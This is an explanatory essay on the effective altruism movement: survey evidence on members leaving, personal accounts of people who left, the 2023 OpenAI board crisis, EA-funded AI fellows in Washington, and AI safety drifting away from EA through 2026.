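No direct evidence shows that this happened, and one pattern suggests that many dissatisfied members stay. In 2024, members who had joined before 2010 rated their satisfaction with the community at 6.25 on average, while those who had joined that year rated it at 7.55. If unhappy people soon left, the earliest members ought to be the most satisfied. Either people grow less satisfied over time or the earliest members were always harder to please.

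Members' memories are not much help either. Rethink Priorities matched some respondents to the December 2023 survey with the answers they had given just after FTX collapsed. They had rated the community 7.4 at the time, but a year later they remembered rating it 6.9. They may have been thinking of a later low point, when more of the story had come out, or events since then may have made them remember their rating as lower than it was.

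When Rethink Priorities asked members in 2024 whether they would still be involved in three years, 86% thought it likely and 5% thought it unlikely. The answers in 2022 were almost the same. But if 11% of members leave each year, about 29% will leave within three years. Members may be overconfident, as people often are about their own commitments, or the 11% figure may be too high, or both. The survey also did not reach people who had already left.

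Todd proposed a better method, which is to choose a group of members, record how involved they are, and track down every one of them five years later. This would cost more than a web survey, but it would count the people who no longer open the movement's emails.

### The complaints a year after FTX

The December 2023 survey gives the fullest picture of how the crisis changed the people who stayed. Thirty-nine per cent said they had become less engaged over the past year, 29% said they had become more engaged, and 31% reported no change. More of them had changed how they talked about the movement than what they did for it:

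- 31% had stopped using the name "EA" but still promoted its ideas or projects.
- 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA, and 6% had stopped for good.
- 7% had stopped using EA's online forums and groups.
- About 5% had stopped going to events.
- 4% had stopped working on any EA project.
- 2.5% had stopped donating to EA causes.

People who stopped calling themselves effective altruists may have done so for tactical reasons, since the press was covering Bankman-Fried's trial heavily. Most of those who took more drastic steps were dissatisfied with the community.

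Rethink Priorities also invited everyone, happy or not, to explain any dissatisfaction in their own words, and 304 people did. The researchers sorted the answers by subject and by how important each person considered them. These were the subjects that people most often called very important:

- how the movement chooses its causes (22%)
- its leadership (20%)
- diversity, inclusion and justice (19%)
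- scandals (18%)
- too much focus on AI, existential risk or the far future (16%)

People could give several reasons, and most complaints about AI also counted as complaints about causes, so the figures can't be added up. With 304 answers, each figure could be off by four or five percentage points, so their order means little. When minor complaints are included, diversity was the most common, at 38%, though a few of the people who raised it thought the movement gave it too much attention.

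Only 13% named FTX as a very important reason, though that was far more than named any other scandal, including the recent crisis at OpenAI (4%), sexual harassment (3%) and Nonlinear (1%). Fewer than 1% mentioned the purchase of Wytham Abbey, despite all the coverage it had received.

Most dissatisfied members gave reasons other than the fraud, and several of their complaints predated FTX by years. But the crisis may have mattered more than the 13% figure suggests. One of the researchers thought it had reduced people's trust in the main organisations, which many had assumed were competent, and had made them more receptive to other criticisms. About 41% agreed that the movement had a "vacuum of leadership", although the same researcher considered the question somewhat leading, and 46% wanted the community to change more than it already had.

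### Guessing why other people left

Most people who complain about a movement stay in it, so their complaints are an imperfect guide to why others leave. The researcher who made the 2018 estimate guessed that people usually leave for mundane reasons, such as graduating, moving to another town, having a child or becoming interested in something else. He had identified strongly with the atheist movement from 2009 to 2011, then drifted away, partly because he had discovered effective altruism.

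In the 2019 EA Survey, 18% of respondents said their interest in the movement had fallen over the past year, while 43% said it had risen. The most common reason given for a fall was being too busy (18%). Another 12% said they didn't share the movement's preferred causes or were frustrated that one cause had come to dominate, and 10% felt they had already learned the main lessons and had little more to gain.

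Respondents gave different reasons for other people's departures. About a quarter of them knew somebody who had been involved in EA and no longer was, as did 72% of those who knew more than ten members well enough to ask a favour. Asked why such a person had lost interest, they chose these reasons most often:

- lack of interest in the ideas, or of motivation (31%)
- bad experiences with other effective altruists (30%)
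- no practical way to apply the ideas in their lives (28%)
- no friends or community who shared the interest (25%)
- a change in circumstances (21%)

The researchers asked only about people who seemed a good fit for the movement, so the list leaves out many who decided early that it wasn't for them. When respondents explained why the most heavily involved people had left, they were much less likely to suggest a lack of interest and much more likely to suggest bad experiences or a change in circumstances.

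Ben West (2021) interviewed about 20 people who knew the subject well, mostly organisers of groups outside universities, and reported similar answers in *Retention in EA*. West worked for CEA, which had made keeping members one of its three main goals. Eleven interviewees said people left because they couldn't find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned a poor cultural fit, personal conflict or disagreement about causes. Seven mentioned an event such as a move or a new baby, after which people meant to come back but never did, and five mentioned burnout or poor mental health. One thought personal conflict nearly always played some part when a heavily involved member left.

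One reader warned that these were organisers' impressions of other people's motives. Someone who "couldn't find a way to contribute" might simply have failed to get a job at an EA organisation and gone to do equally useful work elsewhere. West agreed that such a person hadn't really left. But he suspected that some people had given up because they didn't suit the few careers the movement recommended most strongly, and had concluded that it had no place for them.

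Only one of West's interviewees mentioned disagreement over causes, but less than three years later it was among the most common serious complaints. The contrast is striking even though the two groups were answering different questions. The movement had shifted further towards AI in the meantime, which might explain it. It's also possible that people unhappy about the causes tended to complain but stay, or that they left without telling their local organiser why.

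West also asked why people stayed. Twelve interviewees mentioned friends and community, and only six mentioned wanting to do good. He also guessed, with great uncertainty, that EA kept its members about as well as, or slightly better than, the American civil rights movement and large religious programmes for high school students, but perhaps slightly less well than vegetarianism.

### Infatuation, doubt and distance

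In July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner described people who throw themselves into effective altruism for years and then gradually come to feel negatively about it. She thought the movement was failing to notice this kind of departure, and she divided the process into three phases.

**Infatuation.** Someone who has worried for years about the state of the world discovers thousands of people who take the same problems seriously, along with books, Oxford professors and billionaire donors. They feel they have come home. These people seem to have worked everything out, so the newcomer accepts their conclusions, including a few that seem slightly off, and may change career or drift away from old friends. Established members who think the newcomer is promising offer praise, travel and a good salary, which strengthens the feeling.

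**Doubt.** Months or years later, the person asks about something that never quite made sense. Some members give poor answers, and others say they believe it because somebody impressive does. The person meets the impressive people and finds them clever but much less reliable than everyone had assumed. By now the person finds it frightening to ask whether the movement is wrong, because so much of their life depends on its being right.

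During distancing, the person slowly accepts that effective altruism can't provide what they hoped for. They may feel that they have wasted years, and that their colleagues and former heroes are misguided or even doing harm. Most then gradually stop taking part.

Toner argued that these are the people the movement should want to hear from. They know its arguments and organisations from the inside, so they are unusually likely to have serious criticisms. But by the time they can put those criticisms into words, they have usually lost faith in the community's ability to correct itself, and few want to spend another month writing a careful essay for its members.

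Toner thought part of the trouble was that newcomers heard very different claims in the same confident tone. It is well established that money for fighting poverty goes further in poor countries. It is far less certain that humanity has a more than 5% chance of going extinct this century, and less certain still that you personally should work on preventing it. She urged members to keep their friends outside the movement, to remember which of their beliefs they held only because they trusted somebody, and not to build a career on a conclusion they didn't understand. She called herself "quasi-disillusioned" and suspected that she had stayed partly because she had gone through the three phases early and fairly quickly.

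She based this on knowing at least a handful of such people, which doesn't show how common they are, but the 2024 EA Survey is consistent with her account. In the survey, 18% of highly engaged members said their involvement had harmed their mental health, compared with 9% of less engaged members. Highly engaged members were also more likely to say it had helped their mental health (40% against 33%), so deep involvement may intensify both good and bad experiences.

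The best support for the idea that the most deeply involved members leave silently comes from the 2019 survey. Respondents were much more likely to say they didn't know why an acquaintance had left if that person had been one of these members.

### What leavers wrote

Published accounts come only from people who chose to speak, so they can't show how many leave in silence. They are useful for seeing whether the three phases are recognisable and what persuaded these people to speak.

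The former employee in *An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (2024), published on the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's blog Mathbabe, went through phases very like Toner's. She read Singer's essay at school and loved it. At the University of St Andrews, a friend brought her to an EA meeting, and she helped start a branch of One for the World, which asks students to promise 1% of their income to charities that GiveWell recommends. She was "totally diehard" about it and went to work for the organisation after graduating.

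Her doubts began with other members. She came to think the movement was full of people who wanted an excuse to discuss philosophy and call it a job. Senior figures hired recent graduates as assistants and sent them to collect the laundry, because they thought their own time was better spent on AI. She thought the movement's idea of impact left no room for art, love or community, and she disliked its turn from present suffering to the far future. She was also frightened by how carefully CEA had worked out ways to attract 19-year-olds.

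Some of her details are doubtful. She guessed that at least 80% of members were straight white men, but in the 2024 survey only 69% were men. Her account of pledges is more valuable, because she had watched people break them. Students signed up before they had an income, and a year or two later, when money started leaving their bank accounts, some had forgotten why they had agreed and cancelled. CEA's student groups recruited fewer people but won them over so completely that those people rearranged their careers. In her experience, it was easier to get people to pledge than to keep them giving, unless they also joined the community, which she found very unhealthy.

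A woman from the Global South who had joined at university gave a more painful account on the EA Forum. She thought she had found the clever, kind people she had been looking for since childhood. Five years later she was burned out and having nightmares about things that had happened to her in the movement, some of which she kept private. At one conference she had a panic attack after seeing a particular person in a workshop, and had to leave. She had also passed up good opportunities to avoid people who had hurt her, since the same few people turned up as colleagues, housemates and possible employers.

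She also objected to CEA's decision to concentrate on famous universities. She understood the reasoning, but reading it disheartened her and made her feel less worthy of belonging. A member of CEA's university team replied that she had also felt uncomfortable when she first heard of the policy, but that she still thought it was right.

This woman had hesitated to write her post at all, and she took it down for a while. Toner had blamed silence mainly on exhaustion, but this writer was afraid. She said that people who criticise EA openly can be privately excluded from jobs and social circles.

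Others spoke because they were asked. Dave Banerjee wrote *University EA Groups Need Fixing* after he had stepped down as president of Columbia's group and dissociated himself from the movement, and he explained that he was sharing his concerns by request. The St Andrews graduate was answering an interviewer's questions. Toner's picture therefore seems broadly right, though it is hopeful that people who have left will often explain themselves if asked.

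Elizabeth Van Nostrand fell in love with the movement, tried to change it and fell out of love with it. She told this story in a podcast, which she introduced in *Why I quit effective altruism and why Timothy Telleen Lawton is staying* (2024). Among other things, she had argued at length that advocates of veganism in EA were not honest about the diet's health downsides, and that other members let them get away with it. Telleen-Lawton (2024) wrote in *EA: Renaissance or Diaspora?* that she quit when she felt her warnings were repeatedly ignored.

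Each of the two friends tried to change the other's mind. Telleen-Lawton ended up agreeing that he would have left too if he had had his friend's experience. But he still believed the movement was ready for a renaissance, so he planned to challenge it to meet his standards of integrity, and to leave if he decided it never would.

Readers disagreed about whether Van Nostrand's evidence justified leaving. One had never heard a vegan in the movement deny that the diet involved trade-offs, and thought a few uncorrected comments on Facebook proved very little. Another replied that misleading people about their health to change what they eat lets the ends justify the means, and that effective altruists had recently seen the harm this reasoning can do. The second reader has the better argument about principle, but the first was asking how widespread the dishonesty was, which nobody had measured.

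A board member of Effective Ventures told Van Nostrand that he read nearly everything she wrote and sometimes cited her warnings to other leaders. But he admitted that after more than a year on the board, he didn't know how to use his position to change the movement. If her warnings were reaching people who were also unsure what to do, she could hardly have known they were having an effect. She said she had pushed so hard because she was one of the few critics who knew the movement well and didn't depend on it for money. Even so, most discussions of EA gave her a feeling she compared to battery acid.

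### Leaving over the ideas

Some people leave without going through anything like Toner's phases. A former insider called Lila, who reported no mistreatment, wrote in *Why I left EA* that she had stopped believing in utilitarianism. She thought morality was largely a product of history, culture and psychology, so she saw no reason to accept a conclusion that felt wrong just because it followed from a tidy principle.

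Her main example was violence. Most people think it far worse for a parent to break a child's arm than for the child to break it by falling out of a tree. But she wrote that effective altruists often talk as if a death in a civil war were no different from a death from malaria. She pointed out that far more people flee war than disease, which suggests that people consider violence worse. She therefore thought GiveWell paid too little attention to violence and exploitation.

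After she gave up utilitarianism, she no longer had a reason to favour work on existential risk, because the case for it depends on expected value, or donations to help farmed animals, which she had supported only because there are so many animals. She still agreed with the remaining advice, to give generously and check that charities work, but didn't think it distinctive enough to keep her in the community.

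Lila asked readers not to try to change her mind. Several wrote long replies anyway, though some said these were for other readers. One argued that an expected value calculation can give extra weight to violence, so she had found a flaw in particular estimates and not in the method. Another cited a 2015 survey in which 44% of members were not utilitarians. Lila could therefore have stayed, but neither point gave her a reason to want to, and having to defend herself line by line probably wouldn't have persuaded her to return.

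In *Why I'm leaving* (2024), MRo described "a story of growing apart". MRo had first admired a movement with concrete projects, but its focus then moved to existential risk, and later to the possible effects of possible technologies on hypothetical beings. MRo understood the reasoning, but thought that a movement that keeps accepting smaller probabilities of larger benefits eventually loses its soul. MRo also thought the movement risked becoming "an intellectual pyramid scheme" if it valued recruitment and fundraising far above concrete progress.

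An employee of Open Philanthropy replied that MRo could follow charities and development economists on Twitter and set the EA Forum to hide unwelcome topics. This might well have made MRo's reading more enjoyable, but it would not have changed what the movement did with its money and recruits.

MRo had never posted much and had taken years to open a forum account. People like MRo were never infatuated enough to suffer much when they left, and they may far outnumber the people Toner had in mind. In estimates made before FTX, the less involved members left most often.

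### When the movement isn't the cause

Toner advised people who felt doubts to lean into them. One reader of her essay thought this would have been bad advice for him. Over ten years he had joined social justice groups, then effective altruism, then academic debates in economics, and had become disillusioned with all three. Each time he had a convincing explanation, such as elitism or virtue signalling, which may have been partly true. But he eventually noticed that "the common denominator in my disillusionment was me". He felt the problems in each group about ten times more strongly than the benefits. Making friends elsewhere helped, because he found he was still disillusioned when no effective altruists were around.

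Another reader, aged 30, had described similar feelings to a man in his forties. He told her they sounded less like a problem with EA than like growing up, and she thought he was exactly right.

Many members join at about 20, when people commonly expect a cause or a career to give their lives meaning and then find that it can't do so alone. Some would have had the same crisis in a church or a political party. That doesn't excuse the movement, because a group that recruits idealistic students and encourages them to reorganise their lives around it should expect such crises. It also doesn't explain the woman's panic attack or Van Nostrand's complaint about honesty, since Van Nostrand's temperament has no bearing on whether her complaint was accurate.

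### Stepping back and coming back

Members can also leave gradually. *If you're unhappy, consider leaving*, an essay on the EA Forum, advised persistently unhappy members to keep giving but to stop relying on the movement for friends, income or self-respect. It argued that someone with an ordinary job elsewhere can criticise the movement without fear, find out which of its ideas still seem true from a distance, and come back later if they want to.

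Readers raised two good objections. Coming back may be harder than it sounds, because by then a person may have a new job in a new city and feel awkward about reappearing. And if the dissatisfied people all leave, those who remain will agree with one another even more. A third reader was puzzled because, by the essay's definition, he and nearly everyone he knew in EA had already left. He worked for an EA organisation, but most of his friends were outside the movement and he didn't rely on the salary.

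Some people who leave later return. LotteG discovered effective altruism as a first-year undergraduate in 2016, left and later rejoined, as she describes in *There and back again* (2024). It was her first post on the forum, and she said she wouldn't have written it if the site hadn't been encouraging people to publish unfinished drafts that week. Estimates that treat a few years' absence as permanent would have wrongly counted her as lost.

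Most of the others also kept some of the movement's ideas or habits. The St Andrews graduate told her interviewer that she still gave 1% of her income and was close to her old colleagues, but had no interest in the conferences or the forum. MRo intended to keep donating and supporting effective projects under another name. The woman who had the panic attack planned to concentrate on her research field, and Lila still endorsed veganism. People who had lost interest in doing good altogether had less reason to write a farewell, so leavers as a group are probably less faithful to the ideas than these accounts suggest.

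## AI safety separates from effective altruism, 2023–2025

MRo left effective altruism because the movement had turned towards AI. Other members were leaving because they thought AI was the most important problem in the world, and they no longer needed the movement to work on it.

People who wanted to work on AI safety had more options outside effective altruism after November 2022, when FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. Millions of people tried the chatbot, and worry about advanced AI soon spread beyond the fringe. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November the British government held an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test advanced models. MacAskill (2025) noted in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that a newcomer to technical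 safety research could by then start on about $1 million a year, including shares, at some employers.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive. They wrote that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who had written about disillusioned effective altruists the year before. They sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, and their duty was to humanity rather than to investors.

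The decision lasted four days. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal had derailed a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*). D'Angelo stayed and was joined on the board by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary (Fortune, 2023).

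Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) reported that three of the six directors on OpenAI's old board had deep ties to EA. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded her current employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA. Two months earlier, OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists. Toner had at least called herself "quasi-disillusioned", but the denial is very hard to defend in McCauley's case.

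The third was D'Angelo, and the case for including him was weak. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* disputed his inclusion, noting that users of the EA Forum had mentioned Toner 87 times and McCauley 24 times, but had never mentioned D'Angelo. If the objection is right, committed effective altruists had two of the six votes and couldn't have removed Altman without two people who had little to do with the movement.

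Toner explained herself more fully in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright to the board, and that the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, Fortune (2024) reported. She also said he had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

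Two years later she and two of her former colleagues made similar accusations at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever testified he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever said he later signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. McCauley testified that the directors had real doubts about whether they could believe Altman, at a time when she thought the stakes for AI safety were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

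It is less clear that the directors acted out of fear of AI. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers attributed Altman's removal to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They found that the directors had acted within their authority, but hastily and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The lawyers worked for a board that took over when Altman returned, but the old directors' own statements agree with the lawyers' main finding.

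Trust and safety are hard to separate here, however. A director who thinks the company's product might become catastrophic has more reason to insist on accurate information about it. EA may have made Toner and McCauley stricter, though a director who never thought about extinction could also object to learning about a major product from Twitter.

### Who took the blame

Commentators blamed effective altruism for the crisis at OpenAI within days. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared the crisis with the fall of FTX a year before. Khosla, who was OpenAI's first venture investor and had a lot to lose from the turmoil, described EA as the directors' "religion" in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*.

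A more serious complaint was that the directors had been incompetent. They had apparently not consulted lawyers or communications advisers beforehand, which Semafor attributed to EA's "strange detachment from practical expertise". That explanation fits only two of the four directors. D'Angelo and Sutskever made the same mistakes, though both held senior posts at multibillion-dollar companies they had helped to found.

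Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round, concluded that the world should not rely on such voluntary governance schemes. One critic on the EA Forum thought the trouble had started much earlier, when the movement gave OpenAI money and credibility in return for a board seat before it had good reason to trust Altman. According to the critic, the movement's members then mostly avoided criticising him until the directors dismissed him without warning.

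Tallinn's conclusion is well supported. Open Philanthropy had expected its seat on the board to provide most of the benefit of its $30 million grant in 2017. In 2023 the board used its strongest power, and the staff and the largest investor reversed the decision within a week. People worried about safety also had less influence at OpenAI afterwards. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the company's preparations for AGI, testified at the Musk trial that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in safety. During 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team and another that worked on keeping very advanced AI under human control.

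### Fellows in Washington

Critics were already attacking Open Philanthropy over its influence on government. In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from more immediate rules that would restrain technology companies to distant catastrophes.

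The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had started with $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon trained people with technical expertise, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helped them find one- or two-year placements. The dozen fellows were a tiny fraction of congressional staff, but some worked where they could have considerable influence. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* found staff funded by Open Philanthropy in all three Senate offices that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had chosen to investigate AI.

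Horizon aimed to supply expertise that government lacked. The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out that policymakers had already struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy. Senators needed people who could explain AI to them, but few people who understood it well were looking for work in Congress.

The influence was less hidden than Lazzaro (2023) suggested by calling it covert. Open Philanthropy had published the names and careers of the 15 people in the first class of a similar fellowship it ran itself. But a voter could hardly be expected to find that page, or to know that the person briefing a senator on AI got the job through a foundation with strong views on the subject.

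Critics also suspected that the fellows' priorities suited AI companies. Politico later reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and IBM were helping to fund another group of AI fellows, placed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Two of the senators who received them, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, already had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. The companies would have had less reason to pay for more fellows if the existing ones had already served their interests. But both programmes raise the concern that Congress was learning about AI from people whose salaries depended on donors with a stake in AI policy.

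### Dropping the name

After FTX, the OpenAI crisis and the reports from Washington, many people in AI safety had good reason to avoid calling themselves effective altruists. They also wanted to form alliances with people in government and industry who had no interest in moral philosophy, and a label associated with views on animals, charity and the far future made that harder.

Two years after warning that AI safety might eat EA, MacAskill wrote that in some ways this seemed to be happening, and that AI safety now had its own institutions. On university campuses, AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups. He also met many people, especially at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, who regarded EA as a "legacy movement" that would fade away and were fine with that.

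The change helped students who wanted to work on AI, because they no longer had to sit through weeks of other subjects first. Organisers are also more honest about what they hope for when they call their club an AI safety club. But its members may never have to ask whether they could do more good by working on malaria.

80,000 Hours made a similar choice in 2025, when it began to focus mainly on helping the development of AGI go well. It had spent more than a decade helping people compare problems, so some members took the change to mean that the comparison was over. Others started sending students to another careers organisation, Probably Good. One member counted 148 jobs that Probably Good had listed on its website over four days in 2026, of which it labelled only ten as AI safety.

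Open Philanthropy also changed its name in 2025, to Coefficient Giving, and its old pages, such as *Technology Policy Fellowship*, now appear on the Coefficient Giving website. The change is weak evidence of a separation, since the old name didn't mention effective altruism either. The funder still supports the movement's older causes. According to a member of the movement who followed the funder's grants, it added $175 million to the $100 million it already planned to give through GiveWell for 2026.

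### What members wanted in 2024

The 2024 EA Survey is one measure of whether members were turning to AI along with organisations. About 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, and they could name more than one top priority.

| Cause | Top or near-top priority | Top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | about 70% | 35% |
| Global health and poverty | about 70% | 30% |
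| Biosecurity (preventing pandemics and biological attacks) | 62% | 15% |
| Animal welfare | about 55% | 21% |
| Mental health | 19% | 5% |

Global poverty clearly led the first of these ratings, in 2015. It still led in the results Rethink Charity published in 2019, with 62% calling it a top or near-top priority, compared with 44% to 49% for AI risk. AI therefore caught up over the next five years without poverty becoming less popular. The causes that became less popular after 2020 included climate change, mental health and nuclear security.

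Some of the longer-term change came from people who changed their minds. In 2019, 42% of respondents said they favoured a different cause than when they joined. Of those who named their earlier cause, 57% had started with global poverty. When all respondents had to choose a single broad cause, 41% chose the long-term future, the largest share.

The 2024 survey also asked people to divide the movement's resources between causes. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, gives these averages:

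- people alive today or in the near future: 36.6%
- the long term, including global catastrophes: 35.0%
- animals in the near term: 24.3%
- everything else: 10.0%

These averages add up to 105.9% because some people left categories blank and the researchers averaged each category separately. Scaled to 100%, the first two are about 35% and 33%, so respondents gave those two categories nearly equal amounts of money.

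Highly engaged members allocated 38.9% to the long term and 29.6% to present-day human causes, while less engaged members allocated 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively. Respondents also split into two camps over whether effects on the very long-term future matter most, with fewer people in between.

Highly engaged members are more likely to run the movement's organisations, which helps to explain why those organisations turned to AI. But even these members would have given the long term less than two-fifths of the resources. One reader suggested that people worried about AI might count it as a near-term cause, since many expect a crisis within ten years. The researchers replied that people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to the long term, so most respondents probably didn't count AI as near-term.

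An organisation such as 80,000 Hours can reasonably specialise even if its members want variety, as long as other organisations cover the remaining areas, but the members who felt crowded out doubted that any would.

### Crowded out by AI

*The sad decline of effective altruism* is an insider's account of this feeling. Its writer was one of the first people to take the Giving What We Can pledge and helped to run a university group in the mid-2010s, when the group focused mainly on global poverty and many members also cared about animals. The writer now sees a movement that craves strange new ideas and has largely dropped the global poor. That overstates how far members' priorities had changed, since poverty still tied for first place in the survey, but it is a fairer description of what the best-known leaders were writing about.

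Some people felt crowded out even though they agreed about AI. A member with an academic career in another field wrote in 2026 that many people like them accept that AI is the most important issue of the time. But they had doctorates, jobs and friends elsewhere, often because they had followed the movement's advice ten years earlier, and they didn't plan to start again. Someone in global health who can attend two conferences a year may now learn more at a global health conference than at one where most people want to discuss AI. The member still wanted to use evidence to do a lot of good, but no longer found the community helpful.

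Others replied that Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had directed $25 million to charities in 2022 and $140 million in 2024, and that more groups were funding work outside AI than before. The academic admitted overstating the shortage of money but said there had been far more grants and fellowships for individuals five years earlier. Both sides may be right, because a malaria charity can receive more money than ever while a philosopher or economist finds fewer reasons to attend the movement's events.

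One reader rejected the premise that AI should come first, arguing that so many people were competing for AI safety jobs that one more applicant did little good. The reader also thought that AI deserves top priority only within a certain range of beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is. If it is very unlikely, other dangers matter more, and if it is almost inevitable, people would do better to improve lives in the meantime. The argument about jobs is stronger, because even a small chance of preventing extinction has a high expected value, so the range could be very wide.

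### Leaving in order to work on AI

Members who moved into AI safety and stopped using the EA name withdrew in a different sense, since most still believed in the aim. Ben Todd's estimates of dropouts would not have included them. In 2025 one longtime member described the trend as "more of a tidal wave", but nobody has counted them.

This member did not object to people dropping the label, but feared that they would forget why they had taken up AI in the first place. To illustrate this, the member described a partly fictional retreat of about 25 people, held by a former EA group with a new, neutral name. Only three or four were vegetarian, where the member would once have expected about 70%. A talk on earning to give drew polite nods and basic questions, and slightly offended a few people. Nearly all the other sessions were about AI.

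The argument was that people first pursue influence as a means and then come to pursue it for its own sake. For example, a policy group avoids talking about extinction so that officials will take it seriously, and it hires people with impressive careers who know little about the danger. It plans to use its reputation later, when there is a law worth passing, but by then its staff may care mostly about the reputation itself.

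A reader set out three ways in which this could happen:

- **Waiting too long:** the group never stops gathering influence, because it could always use a little more.
- **Changing by small steps:** each new employee cares slightly less about catastrophe, and the people who care most notice and leave.
- **Following status:** among effective altruists, people win respect by working on extinction, but in Washington they win it by working on whatever is in the news.

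The reader guessed the last was the most common. The member's remedy was to keep asking whether an AI project does more good than preventing children's deaths or animal suffering on factory farms.

This is a plausible account of how organisations drift, but a partly fictional retreat is poor evidence that they were drifting. The number of vegetarians at a retreat is also a poor measure of how well people do AI safety research. The member admitted that few of the compromises so far seemed foolish. Some of what looked like drift was interest in discrimination or fraud, harms that AI was already causing and the field had long neglected.

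### Does AI need a moral movement?

The person in charge of 80,000 Hours' website argued in a memo that year that work on AI still needed a movement that talked openly about right and wrong. The argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows which actions will make the arrival of AGI go well, so people working on it must keep thinking for themselves and changing course.
2. They will face moral questions that common sense can't settle, such as whether AI systems should have rights or whether it would be good for the United States to win a race to AGI.
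3. AI attracts a great deal of money, power and hype, and people resist these more easily in a community that respects them for doing what is right.
4. Effective altruists already try to think flexibly and in moral terms, and no other group does both while caring about AI.

The memo compared EA with the alternatives. It described rationalists as flexible but more interested in reasoning well than in doing good, and professional AI safety researchers as becoming more practical and less inclined to return to first principles. The author accepted that a new movement might suit the purpose better, but thought it would take too long to build.

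The second step is the most convincing, because a researcher who can make a machine follow instructions still has to ask whose instructions it should follow. The third is harder to accept after FTX, because a moral community can also make people less suspicious of anyone who shares its language. Effective altruists talked about morality constantly, and many still trusted a man who was stealing from his customers.

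### MacAskill's third way

In October 2025, MacAskill proposed that EA take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, rather than fade away or return to focusing on poverty, animals and charitable giving. This would include problems that AI safety researchers mostly left alone, such as the character and welfare of AI systems, AI that manipulates people's beliefs, small groups using AI to seize power, and the rules for settling space. He suggested that about 15% of members should work mainly outside the movement's established causes for now, rising to 30% or more, and that at least 30% of its course content should cover such subjects.

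His main reason was neglectedness. MATS and similar schemes were training plenty of AI safety researchers, while hardly anybody was preparing people to work on the other problems. He thought one more person working on those problems would usually do more good than one more safety researcher. But he acknowledged that few organisations yet existed to employ such people, and expected most people to follow other careers until the new areas were ready.

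He also thought the movement was "intellectually adrift", although CEA reported growth of 20–25% in 2025. MacAskill welcomed the growth but believed that improving the movement's culture now mattered more. Since FTX, he wrote, leading organisations had worried too much about the EA brand, and online debate had dwindled as a result. He wanted members to accept that they would be controversial whatever they did, and to argue for what they thought was true.

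MacAskill added, more tentatively, that people with an EA outlook achieve more even within AI safety. He relied partly on a colleague's list of prominent researchers who had written on the EA Forum and partly on cases he couldn't discuss. The list doesn't show that the outlook helped these researchers achieve more, because the movement had for years provided much of the field's money and many of its recruits. A large share of the leading researchers would have had some connection with it anyway.

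MacAskill recognised that readers who expect AI to escape human control may think the plan is a distraction. *The sad decline of effective altruism* makes a related objection to working on laws for space. If researchers succeed in building a friendly AGI, it could write better laws than we can, and if they fail, the laws won't matter. That is a good reason to put safety first, but it assumes that whoever controls a friendly AGI will ask it to write fair laws, which a government or company that wanted to keep the power for itself might not do.

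## Anthropic's wealth and Washington's attacks, 2026

In October 2025 MacAskill was urging people not to let effective altruism fade away. Less than a year later the Trump administration was denouncing it by name. In November 2026 Anthropic, which people close to the movement had helped fund and staff, went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Newspapers had not written so much about EA since FTX collapsed.

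### The September dispute

In September 2026 several leading figures in AI, including Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of catastrophic risks and called for slower development. Several AI researchers had also resigned over safety, according to Kanchwala's *'Attempted Coup'*.

President Trump dismissed the warnings. Scribner reported that on 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". On social media he likened fears of AI to "Russiagate" and his impeachments.

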